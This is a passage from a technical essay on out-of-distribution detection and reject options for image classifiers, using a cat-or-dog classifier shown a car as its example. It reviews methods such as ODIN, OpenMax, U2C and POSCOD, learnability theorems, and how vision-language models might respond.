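The simplest design computes one score for each picture and refuses if the score crosses a threshold. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* describes the classifier's own confidence as perhaps the most obvious score, but cites experiments from 2016 in which it did not work very well. ODIN, the detector that Li and Hoiem used to measure novelty, improves on it by dividing the raw class scores by a large temperature and changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. The pixel change usually has a larger effect on familiar pictures. The temperature helps because the result then depends on how far the top score leads the others compared with how much the others vary. With only two labels there is just one other score, so the temperature can't help the cat-or-dog classifier. Choosing ODIN's settings also requires some outliers.

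A common threshold is the level that 95% of held-out pictures of familiar pets stay below. The system then refuses about one such picture in 20, along with any pictures of cars it catches.

A second design gives the classifier a third label, "neither". The engineer collects pictures that fit neither class, gives them this label and trains as usual. A picture of a car then has a correct label, and the classifier can be calibrated on it. But RBC Borealis reports that the approach works poorly in practice because the collected outliers do not cover every kind of picture the classifier might receive. A network that has learned "neither" from pizzas and aeroplanes may still label a car as a cat.

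OpenMax adds the extra label without collecting any outliers. It records the average raw scores for each class, measures how far a new picture's scores are from those averages, and lowers the top scores if the distance is unusually large. The amount it removes becomes the score for "unknown". In a simplified example, a picture of a car scores 4 for cat and −1 for dog. OpenMax cuts the cat score to 1 and moves the other 3 to "unknown", so softmax gives 12% cat, 2% dog and 87% unknown. This works only if the car's scores differ from those of a typical cat.

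Engineers can also generate artificial outliers. *Out-of-distribution II* describes a 2018 method that produces images resembling the training pictures but belonging to no known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) takes a similar approach to text, adds a third label for the synthetic outliers, and reports lower risk than its score-based baselines.

An extra label can mean "unsure" as well as "neither". *Know When to Abstain* (2025) lists two methods, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, that add a "reject" class and train the model to abstain. If the model also uses that class for difficult pets, the user again cannot tell from the label whether the picture shows a blurred dog or a car. Another option is to drop softmax and give each label its own yes-or-no probability, so a car can get 3% for cat and 2% for dog.

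### Merging a detector with the classifier

A third design keeps the two-label classifier and adds a separate detector for unfamiliar pictures. Usually, if the detector's score is above a threshold, the system reports "neither" with 100% confidence. Otherwise it reports the classifier's probabilities and gives "neither" 0%. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz trace this recipe to Chow, although Chow's rule uses the expected loss from assigning the label rather than a detector's score.

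They find three faults in the switch. It may refuse an easily classified dog because the detector's score is slightly too high. It also always gives "neither" a probability of 0 or 1, so a single car scoring just below the threshold makes the negative log likelihood infinite. Finally, the detector's score may be on a different scale from the classifier's raw scores, and the switch cannot correct this.

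Their replacement, unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), works as follows:

1. Take a set of labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on, and compute the detector's score for each.
2. Give the 5% with the highest scores the new label "neither".
3. Fit a curve that converts the detector's score into a raw score for "neither", choosing the curve that gives the lowest loss on the relabelled set.
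4. For each new picture, apply softmax to the cat score, the dog score and the "neither" score together.

For a picture with scores of 4 for cat and −1 for dog, a "neither" score of 2 gives 87.6% cat, 0.6% dog and 11.8% neither. If the "neither" score is 5, the output becomes 26.8% cat, 0.2% dog and 73.0% neither. The level of the animal scores now matters as well as the gap between them. Scores of −50 and −55 also have a gap of 5, but with a "neither" score of 0 they give almost 100% neither.

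U2C needs no outside pictures, because it relabels the strangest of the ordinary ones as "neither". With cats and dogs, those might be rare breeds or odd poses that were already labelled correctly. The relabelling also builds in an outlier rate of 5%, which may be far from the actual rate when the classifier is used.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested U2C on ImageNet classifiers with four different detectors. The table shows the results for KNN, which scores a picture by its average distance from the nearest held-out pictures in the network's feature space. KNN gained more than the other three detectors on most of the foreign sets. For pictures with a valid label, a refusal counts as an error. For foreign pictures, the error is the share that received one of the thousand ordinary labels.

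| Test pictures | Error, switch | Error, U2C | Calibration error, switch | Calibration error, U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 27.4% | 27.1% | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Known classes, artistic renditions | 81.4% | 82.1% | 54.5 | 57.4 |
| Foreign, similar (SSB-Hard) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| Foreign, similar (NINCO) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| Foreign, distant (iNaturalist) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 19.6 | 14.6 |
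| Foreign, distant (OpenImage-O) | 55.3% | 49.4% | 21.9 | 17.5 |

*Results with the KNN detector, from Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz. Calibration errors are in percentage points.*

U2C improves most rows, but it still labels about half of the distant foreign pictures and 85% of the hardest similar ones. It also does slightly worse on artistic renditions, which have valid labels. The choice of detector matters more. With a detector that measures the distance to the nearest class centre, the plain switch labels only 47.2% of SSB-Hard pictures, but its error on ordinary pictures rises to 34.1%.

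Merging can also undo a correct refusal. If the detector flags a car but the cat score is higher than the "neither" score, the switch refuses while U2C answers "cat". Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz prove that U2C makes fewer errors than the switch on foreign pictures only if such cases are rarer than those where the detector doesn't flag the picture but the animal scores are low enough for U2C to refuse.

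### The best rule for both kinds of mistake

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, ask what the ideal system would do if it knew all the distributions. It would choose the most probable label, and then decide whether to give it by computing

s(x) = r(x) + μ × g(x)

Here r(x) is the chance that the label is wrong for an ordinary picture, and g(x) is the picture's density among outliers divided by its density among ordinary pictures. The system refuses if s(x) is above a threshold. The weight μ on the second term depends on the costs and on π, the share of outliers among incoming pictures.

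This is the earlier cost rule in another form, because the odds that a picture is an outlier, ρ / (1 − ρ), equal g(x) × π / (1 − π). In the worked example, the odds are 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. Labelling an outlier costs 0.8 more than refusing it, so s(x) is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.67 ≈ 0.54. This is again well above the refusal cost of 0.2. If there are no outliers, the second term is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of the same form.

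A system that is excellent at spotting outliers can therefore be poor at deciding when to answer. Franc and his co-authors show this with simulated data whose true distributions are known. They required each method to accept at least 70% of ordinary inputs and at most 20% of outliers. The best possible outlier detector made errors on 15.7% of the ordinary inputs it accepted, compared with 13.3% for the combined rule. The best possible detector of wrong labels could not meet both limits.

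The gains on real pictures were much smaller. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and 80% of ordinary pictures accepted, combining plain confidence with KNN gave an error rate of 0.652% among the accepted ordinary pictures, compared with 0.665% for KNN alone and 0.676% for confidence alone. The improvement over KNN is about one picture in 7,700. The combination was still useful because it matched KNN at separating outliers and matched confidence on a measure of classification accuracy, and neither score alone was best at both.

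A better estimate of g(x) helps more. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove that no method can learn the optimal rule for every possible kind of outlier from labelled ordinary pictures alone. Their method, POSCOD, therefore also uses an unlabelled mixture of ordinary pictures and outliers, as WOODS does. It trains a second classifier to separate the labelled pictures from the mixture, corrects for the ordinary pictures in the mixture, and sums the resulting estimate of g(x) and the chance of a wrong label.

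The table compares it with simpler scores on ImageNet. Each figure is the average of the error rate on accepted ordinary pictures and the share of outliers accepted, summarised over all possible acceptance levels. SIRC is an earlier method that multiplies two scores instead of adding them as the optimal rule does.

| Score | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 17.5 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
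| POSCOD's estimate of g(x) alone | 14.3 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| SIRC with an existing detector (GradNorm) | 17.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| POSCOD, both combined | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

*Lower is better. Figures in percent, from Franc, Paplham and Prusa.*

On iNaturalist and Textures, the estimate of g(x) alone does worse than plain confidence, but adding the two cuts the risk by more than half. This is good evidence that how doubtful the label is and how foreign the input is are separate information. The gain is less certain to be as large on other outliers, because half of the training mixture was outliers from the same datasets as the test outliers.

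Narasimhan and colleagues compared a version that learns from an unlabeled pool with one that uses only labelled CIFAR-100 photographs and an existing detector. When the pool's outliers were random web pictures and the test outliers were house numbers, the combined risk was 0.289 with the pool, 0.223 without it, and 0.318 for plain confidence. When the pool and the test contained the same kind of outlier, the version that used the pool had the lowest risk on five of seven datasets.

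### Joint rejection since 2025

*Know When to Abstain* instead represents all inputs by two distributions, one for those the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong. A car and a misclassified tabby both belong to the second. This suits a system that only has to decide whether to answer, but it doesn't separate inputs that fit no class from those that were misclassified, which was the reason for a separate "neither" output.

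*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distinction and evaluates classifiers with two scores at once. On a standard set of benchmarks, using two scores produced substantially more reliable classifiers than using one. Outlier-detection methods helped notably when the outliers were very different from the known classes but only marginally when they were similar, so these methods should help more with the car than with the fox on a lawn.

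Systems that identify individuals, such as face recognition, have to refuse people they don't know. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) separates three errors in such systems: accepting an unknown person, refusing a known one, and confusing two known people. The relevant risk depends on what the system has decided. With an output of 26.8% cat, 0.2% dog and 73.0% neither, answering "cat" carries a 73.0% risk of labelling an outlier and a 0.2% risk of choosing the wrong animal, while refusing carries a 27.0% risk of rejecting a picture of a cat or dog.

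Their method, MPRisk, adds up the weighted risks and a penalty for refusals that may be due to poor picture quality. A human operator can use the total to decide which answers and refusals to check first. Erlygin and colleagues score this ordering on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On a face benchmark where the system accepted 10% of unknown people, MPRisk scored 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with weights tuned on labelled validation data. Ordinary confidence scored 0.75, so using the wrong weights was worse than not separating the errors at all. The tuned method was best or tied for best in all 12 of their image and audio tests, but an earlier method did better on one text dataset where nearly all the errors were wrongful refusals.

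### What refusing costs

Refusing can discard correct answers. In Li and Hoiem's experiment, a single network labelled 90.5% of the pictures of unseen breeds correctly. A system that refused all of them would lose nine or ten correct answers for each mistake it avoided. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a refusal, answering 100 such pictures gives a total penalty of 9.5, while refusing them all gives 20.

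Supporters of refusal can reply that the cost rule does not require this, because ρ is the probability that no label fits, and "dog" fits a borzoi. But most detectors measure how unfamiliar a picture is, and both a borzoi and a car could score high. The right decision depends on how common each kind of picture is among those flagged. If nine in ten show unseen breeds and one in ten shows a car, the expected cost of answering is 0.9 × 0.095 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.19, slightly less than that of refusing. If half show cars, the expected cost of answering is about 0.55.

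A merged output partly avoids the problem because it keeps the estimate that a plain refusal would discard. If the output is 26.8% cat, 0.2% dog and 73.0% neither, a user can still work out that, if the animal is a cat or a dog, it is almost certainly a cat.

The unknown outlier rate is a harder problem, because the right response to the same picture from the same classifier can depend on it. The blurred furry shape from the discussion of density had a 55% chance of showing neither animal when 4% of the pool were pets, but less than 5% when half were. If the classifier is 99% confident in its label, the system should refuse the shape in the first case, where answering has an expected loss of 0.55, and answer in the second, where the expected loss is 0.06.

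Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the outlier rate from a pool of unlabelled recorded inputs. They train a score to compare a picture's density in the pool with its density among the labelled photographs, and look at pictures that are certainly ordinary. Outliers add nothing to the density of these pictures, so if 90% of the pool is ordinary, the ratio is 0.9 and the outlier rate is the remaining 0.1. The estimate describes only the recorded period, so the engineer has to repeat it when the users or their habits change.

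Another reply is to choose a rule that doesn't depend on the rate of outliers. Franc, Prusa and Paplham let the engineer set limits, for example that the system must accept at least 80% of pets and at most 10% of outliers. Checking the second limit still requires a sample of outliers. The share of answers that are about outliers also still varies with their rate. If 100 of 1,000 pictures are outliers, such a system could answer 720 pets and 10 outliers, so 1.4% of its answers would be about outliers. If 960 are outliers, it could answer 32 pets and 96 outliers, and the share would be 75%.

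Refusals also create work for other people. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a trade-off between the quality of a system's predictions and the number of cases it rejects. Chow's rule represents this work as a fixed penalty per refusal, but a reviewer with a long queue may take longer or make more mistakes, so the thousandth refusal of the day could warrant a larger penalty than the first. The experiments by Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. use benchmark pictures and do not measure a reviewer's time or accuracy, so the engineer still has to find a realistic penalty.

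To limit the workload, Narasimhan and colleagues let the engineer cap the share of all pictures that the system may refuse. But if 960 of 1,000 pictures are outliers and the cap is 20%, the system has to label at least 760 of the outliers as cats or dogs.

Separate outputs are a better way to save work, because the two kinds of refusal need different responses. A reviewer can help with a blurred picture of an animal, but a picture of a car needs only an automatic message that it doesn't seem to show a cat or a dog. How much work this saves depends on how well the system tells the two apart. Erlygin and colleagues point out that a badly corrupted picture of a known individual can look like a very confident case of "unknown". A cat photographed in poor light might likewise get the automatic message instead of going to the reviewer.

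## Fourth view: a classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot tell

To reject the car, a system needs a score that is higher for the car than for most pets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a network trained only on cats and dogs can't be expected to produce such a score. They see this as a flaw in the whole approach that a better scoring formula won't fix.

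### What two labels teach a network

Training pushes a network to learn whatever separates its classes. Suppose, as a simplification, that a cat-or-dog network reduces every picture to two numbers: how pointed the ears are and how long the muzzle is. These could be enough to label nearly all cats and dogs correctly. The network computes the same two numbers for an aeroplane, whose tail fin might register as a pointed ear. The windows, wheels and runway affect neither number, so the network may answer "cat" with high confidence.

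A network trained with only the labels "cat" and "dog" does not need to learn how pets differ from aeroplanes. Li, Lu and colleagues do not claim that the two are hard to tell apart, and a network trained on both could easily learn to do so.

Most detectors use the classifier's confidence or raw scores, which indicate how well its labels fit. Most others measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. Neither measure is the probability that the picture came from outside the two classes. The classifier can be less confident about a blurred dog than about a car, and a dog in an odd pose can be farther from the training pictures in its features than the car is. If the car and some cat have the same features, neither kind of detector can separate them, because the network also computes its raw scores from the features.

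### Experiments on overlapping features

Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of new pictures correctly. They then showed it dogs and scored each picture by its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the picture's features to the nearest class centre, relative to how much the training features vary in each direction. The AUROC was 53.7%, hardly better than chance. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', because the three-class task never required the network to separate the two animals.

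Dogs resemble cats, so this test is not a close match for the car. Another of their experiments is closer because it is the cat-or-dog example in reverse. They trained LeNet-5, a small and very old network design, to separate cars from trucks, and again tested it on dogs. It classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as on real trucks. A larger network might have kept richer features, so the experiment proves that the failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it happens in modern classifiers.

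For classifiers of ImageNet's thousand classes, they also estimated how well the features could separate known from foreign pictures at best. They trained a linear classifier on the features of pictures labelled as known or foreign, then tested it on further pictures of both kinds. They call it an oracle because a detector in use would not have these labels. The oracle still made errors on the harder collections, and they treat those errors as irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That may be slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary, and a curved one might make fewer errors.

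Even when the features do contain the difference, a detector may not find it. Suppose a network represents each picture with 512 independent numbers, which for pets follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and cars differ from pets in only one of them, by 5 standard deviations. That number alone would identify nearly every car. But suppose a detector adds up the squared distances from the pet average over all 512 numbers. The totals average 512 for pets, with a standard deviation of 32, and 537 for cars, so the detector's AUROC is only about 70%. If an engineer could discard 480 of the 511 useless numbers, the AUROC would rise to about 95%.

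Li, Lu and colleagues made a similar selection with real features. Using both known and foreign pictures, they found the main directions in which the features vary and kept whichever number of them, from 32 to 256, worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by over 10 percentage points on average. But the right directions depended on the foreign pictures. With one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector much worse at spotting textures and photographs from iNaturalist. An engineer therefore needs to know what users will send, such as cars, to have a basis for choosing directions.

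### Doubt about the label and doubt about the origin

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give them, even though they come from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues used label uncertainty to separate such photographs from ImageNet-OOD and got an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also commonly made the opposite mistake of being confident about pictures that fit none of their classes. They were as confident about photographs of striped textures as about ordinary pictures, so uncertainty detected the textures no better than chance.

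Across 14 networks and three foreign collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures also accepted an average of 66.5% of the foreign ones. Thresholds based on raw scores, energy and entropy each accepted more than 60% of the foreign pictures on average.

Their evidence from text is weaker. They tested a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, it accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from image captions, as a useless detector would. But the model's three labels also fit those pairs, so they resemble the borzoi more than the car, and accepting them may have been right. The model still accepted 82.6% of pairs made from questions and Wikipedia text, where the labels fit less well.

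### Tests of the proposed remedies

Li, Lu and colleagues tested several responses that the other views recommend. Outlier exposure helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most collections of new classes, though not handwritten digits, probably because these look so different from ordinary photographs. However, the classifier was over 10% less accurate than one with ordinary training when the appearance of known classes had changed, such as in pictures with added noise or from another source. Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy, but they measured it on ordinary test pictures. A cat-or-dog classifier trained to give low confidence on cars might therefore become worse at recognising borzois. Li, Lu and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want a classifier to cope with unfamiliar members of its classes or to flag them.

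Li, Lu and colleagues argue against ensembles on theoretical grounds. A classifier trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs should have no epistemic uncertainty left, but it would still have no label for a car, so low epistemic uncertainty cannot mean that a picture is familiar. They illustrate this by, in effect, training many versions of a network's last layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data grew, the versions converged, and detection of unfamiliar pictures fell towards the level of a single network.

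The argument is more convincing for a last layer than for a whole network. Once the features are fixed, enough pet images can determine every weight in the last layer, and therefore its output on cars. Whole networks with different features could agree on every possible pet image and still disagree about cars. Whether they do depends on how similarly they learn, and the modest results for disagreement scores on house numbers suggest that relying on this disagreement is unwise.

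According to the paper, adding a "neither" class is the most natural way to correct the mismatch, but its examples have to resemble the pictures the classifier will later receive. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outside class. It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Two kinds of outside object are a very small sample, and the experiments on outlier exposure had already shown that variety matters. A "neither" class built from thousands of kinds of object would be a fairer test, but the classifier would then no longer be trained only on cats and dogs.

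They had less success combining scores. Adding confidence to Mahalanobis distance helped on textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. POSCOD gained much more from combining two scores, but one of them came from a pool that contained outliers.

### What "learnable" means

These experiments concern particular networks. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm could detect outliers without seeing some in training.

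In their setting, an algorithm receives n labelled photographs and produces a classifier that can answer "cat", "dog" or "neither". The classifier's risk is its average loss on a mixture of ordinary pictures and outliers. The algorithm does not know the outliers or their share of the mixture. OOD detection is learnable for a given collection of possible situations if there is one algorithm that satisfies

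average risk − lowest risk that any available classifier could reach ≤ ε(n)

in every situation, where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. "Available" means within the chosen network design. The definition doesn't require a perfect detector, since the algorithm only has to approach the best one available. But the same limit ε(n) has to hold for every situation in the collection, including the least favourable.

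### When pets and outliers overlap

Fang and colleagues say that the two distributions overlap if some region of pictures has positive density in both. Suppose that blurred furry shapes make up 10% of the pictures of pets and 20% of the outliers, and that the two groups are otherwise easy to separate. With a loss of 1 for each mistake, the best policy for the shapes depends on how common outliers are:

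| Share of outliers | Risk if the classifier accepts the shapes | Risk if it refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The labelled photographs are the same in both rows, so an algorithm trained only on such photographs cannot determine which policy is right, even if it is given a million more photographs of pets.

Fang and colleagues generalize this into a condition for detection to be learnable. The lowest risk on the mixture must equal the weighted sum of the lowest risks on each part. A classifier that accepts everything can have zero risk on pets, and one that refuses everything has zero risk on outliers, so the weighted sum is zero. In the example with 10% outliers, the lowest risk on the mixture is 0.02, so the condition fails. They prove that detection is therefore not learnable across all possible situations with any network design, except one so limited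 that it always accepts or always refuses. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

This theorem does not cover the photograph of the car. The photograph lies in the support of the broad distribution of natural images, but the theorem compares the distribution of pets with that of outliers. In the invented web pool, cars made up 5% of all pictures and none of those labelled "cat" or "dog". A clear photograph of a car therefore has positive density among outliers and practically none among pets, so it is outside the region of overlap. If the outliers also include blurred shapes, the theorem applies to the task as a whole, but the shapes cause the unavoidable mistakes. Treating the whole web pool as outliers would create an artificial overlap, because the pool contains cats and dogs.

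### When the supports are separate

Separate supports remove this difficulty, but Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable over all such situations if the network design has a finite VC dimension and allows classifiers that accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the design can divide into two groups in every possible way. It is generally finite for ordinary networks, and a finite VC dimension normally makes supervised learning possible.

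Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the difficulty remains even with no limit on the design. For example, if inputs are points between 0 and 1 and every outlier lies at a single point, the correct detector accepts every point except that one. No algorithm can identify that point from a sample of ordinary points. An algorithm that accepts the gaps between its training points may accept all the outliers, and one that rejects the gaps rejects most ordinary inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that every algorithm has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) in some situation with separate supports, where α is the share of outliers. When half the inputs are outliers, that minimum is 25%.

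Fang and colleagues prove that, with separate supports, a large enough fully connected network makes detection learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the guarantee is almost useless in practice. An algorithm could satisfy it by memorising its training pictures and refusing everything else, since it would eventually see every pet picture that has a real chance of appearing. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10^7,398 different forms.

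### Conditions that make detection possible

The impossible cases include outliers hidden in arbitrarily small gaps between pet images. Garov and Chaudhuri look for assumptions that rule these out and distinguish two kinds of success. With uniform learnability, the engineer can calculate in advance how many photographs are enough for a given level of risk. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but the number of photographs needed depends on the unknown distributions and has no fixed limit.

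| Assumption about pets and outliers | Non-uniform learnability | Uniform learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supports only | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| A known minimum distance between the supports | yes | yes, if the pets' support also has a known maximum width |
| Separate supports, and one of the densities changes smoothly | yes | yes, if the pets' support also has a known maximum width |
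| Separate supports, and the pets' support is convex | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| The same, and the pets' distribution has a density | yes | not guaranteed |

*Results of Garov and Chaudhuri for inputs with two or more dimensions.*

If we know that every outlier is more than 1 unit from every possible pet, a detector can accept anything within 1 unit of a training picture without ever accepting an outlier. On a line, with training pets at 2.0, 2.7 and 3.9, it accepts everything from 1.0 to 4.9. It refuses a car at 7, but it also refuses a pet at 5.5 until the training set includes a pet within 1 unit of it. KNN detectors work similarly, by measuring the distance to the nearest known pictures. Fang and colleagues note that they are consistent when there is such a minimum distance and the space of inputs is suitably bounded.

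A smooth density cannot change by more than a fixed amount over a given distance. If the outliers' density is smooth and zero wherever there are pets, few outliers can lie very close to a pet, so small regions around the training pictures are still fairly safe.

A set is convex if it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. If the set of pictures to accept is convex, the detector can accept everything between its training pictures. Convexity is a less plausible assumption for photographs, because the midpoint between two pictures of dogs looks like a double exposure.

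Whether the car meets any of these conditions depends on whether one measures distance in pixels or in features. In pixels, a black car on snow and a black dog on snow may be closer than two photographs of the same dog, so any safe distance could be so small that the detector would need an enormous number of photographs. Distances between features are often more meaningful, but a cat-or-dog network may place the car among the dogs, leaving no gap. Garov and Chaudhuri expect such gaps in the features of a "suitably trained" network, but Li, Lu and colleagues doubt that training with only two labels is suitable.

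### Modelling the density of pet photographs

An engineer could avoid the classifier's features by refusing any picture that has a low density under a generative model of the labelled photographs. The car has practically no density among pets, so a perfect model would refuse it. Actual models can get this badly wrong, and the house numbers that Zhang and Wischik discuss are an example. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the case in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*

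They measured density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each brightness value, so a lower figure means a higher density. A model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 brightness values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density of a typical house number higher by a factor of about 2^3,300. Likewise, a model trained on clothing assigned a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on faces assigned a higher density to house numbers than to faces. The effect appeared in three kinds of generative model, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

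Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the result for one restricted type of model by the average brightness and variability of the two datasets. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that a common type of model learns relationships between neighbouring pixels that are not specific to the training pictures. The pixels of a plain wall are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever is written on the wall.

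Researchers disagree about whether the models are at fault. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* favours the typical-set explanation and reports success with a new test based on it. On this account, house numbers could have high density even under a correct model of CIFAR-10. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this implausible because it assumes that the supports of the two distributions overlap. They would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with unlimited samples. Its true density should then be zero, so the high estimates are model errors.

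Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath have the better argument for clear cases such as the car. Zhang and Wischik defended the models using bell curves that overlap, so their example doesn't settle what happens when the supports are separate. But the problem is no easier to fix if the model is at fault. Zhang and colleagues show that a small error in a model's estimates can make it miss outliers, even if it generates good pictures and fits new ones well.

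They also prove that no score based only on the distribution of pets can beat chance against every kind of outlier. Suppose 1,000 pictures of pets are equally likely, and an outlier source produces only ten of them. Those ten have the same density as the rest, so a density score cannot distinguish the source from the ordinary distribution. They extend this idea to any score that reduces a picture to one number. They therefore argue that researchers should always specify which outliers they want to detect.

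Li, Lu and colleagues object that density is the wrong quantity even when the model is accurate. A model of pets gives only one of the two densities in the ratio that Zhang and Wischik recommend. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives lower densities the further right an input lies, and its AUROC is about 92%. They likewise found, using the features of an ImageNet classifier, that making a density model fit the known pictures worse steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

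In another of their examples, the training photographs show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of each animal. A model that learns how common each breed is will assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. If the aim is to detect cars, the breeds are irrelevant and the model should represent only the two animals. The model can't learn this from the photographs, because which differences matter depends on what the engineer wants to detect.

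### Replies to the fourth view

Part of the evidence against detectors may come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a response to Li, Lu and colleagues, reports that one widely used benchmark counted a class from the training data as an outlier. A detector that correctly treated those pictures as familiar would have scored worse for doing so. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6%, well below chance, to 91.1%. The paper calls its result complementary to that of Li, Lu and colleagues. It supports their main finding on a different set of tests, in which a detector trained with knowledge of the outliers again did better than detectors without that knowledge.

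The theorems also leave room for useful detectors, because they require one algorithm to succeed in every situation, including those in which the outliers occupy a single point among the pets. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data has helpful properties and typical outliers are easier to detect than the worst ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when outliers differ clearly from the known classes in both meaning and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere, and leave open when detection is possible for outliers similar to the known classes.

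Some results for networks trained without outliers count against the claim that they can't tell. The single networks that Wang and colleagues tested on house numbers did far better than chance at detecting them, though these networks were trained on ten varied classes, which probably require richer features than cats and dogs do. The evidence supports the weaker claim that two-label training cannot guarantee detection.

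The most practical reply is that engineers seldom train a cat-or-dog classifier from scratch. They usually start with a network trained on a large and varied collection of images, then adapt it to the two labels. Such a network may already have learned about wheels, windscreens and roads, and its features can keep much of this information after the adaptation.

Li, Lu and colleagues accept that broad pre-training generally helps. They compared 54 models and found a sudden improvement in detecting ImageNet-OOD among the best models pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains the ImageNet-OOD classes. These models' accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. They had already been trained on similar pictures, and they retained enough from that training to separate such pictures from the thousand classes of the final task. Broad pre-training would probably help a cat-and-dog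 classifier detect a car in the same way, since cars are common in almost any broad collection.

They do not think scale solves the problem. A plain ResNet-18 accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD pictures at the usual confidence threshold, and the largest network they tested, trained on a vast collection of internet pictures, still accepted 56.2%. On that network's features, even the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse. But ImageNet-OOD is a difficult test with a thousand known classes, many of them close to the foreign ones. The experiments don't include a broadly pre-trained network that only has to separate cats and dogs from cars, which should be much easier.

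## Fifth view: a general model should say that the picture shows a car

Broad pre-training can teach a network what cars look like, but a classifier whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog" still can't report one. A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and replies in words, so it doesn't have this limit. If a user uploads a picture of a car and asks "Is this a cat or a dog?", the model can pick an animal, decline to choose, or reply that the picture shows a car.

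### Picking an animal, declining, or naming the car

Naming the car corrects the assumption that the picture shows a cat or a dog. A user who uploaded the wrong photograph learns at once what happened, while "I can't tell" might lead them to take a sharper picture of the same car. The model may name the object wrongly, but calling a van a car hardly matters, because neither is a cat or a dog.

Declining to choose a class commits the model to less than naming the object does. This is an advantage when the picture clearly contains no animal but shows an object that is hard to identify, such as an unusual piece of laboratory equipment.

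Picking an animal is hard to defend for a plain photograph of a car, but the question is some evidence that the picture contains an animal. The user may be asking about a small dog on the back seat, so the model should look for an animal before it objects. A psychologist might also want to know which animal the front of a car resembles more, and the reply "car" would not answer that.

The choice is harder when a program reads the reply. Suppose an animal shelter's website asks the model to reply only "A" for cat or "B" for dog, and files each photograph accordingly. The reply "This is a car" breaks the format. The program might stop, or, if it is badly written, it might read the word "a" as the letter A and file the car under cats. A wrong letter may do less harm than a crash if a volunteer checks every folder, but if nobody checks, an invalid reply that stops the program is safer than a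 valid but false one. The cost rule for refusing still applies, but it must also count the harm of a broken format. The programmer can avoid most of the problem by allowing a third letter for "neither" and a separate field for what the picture shows.

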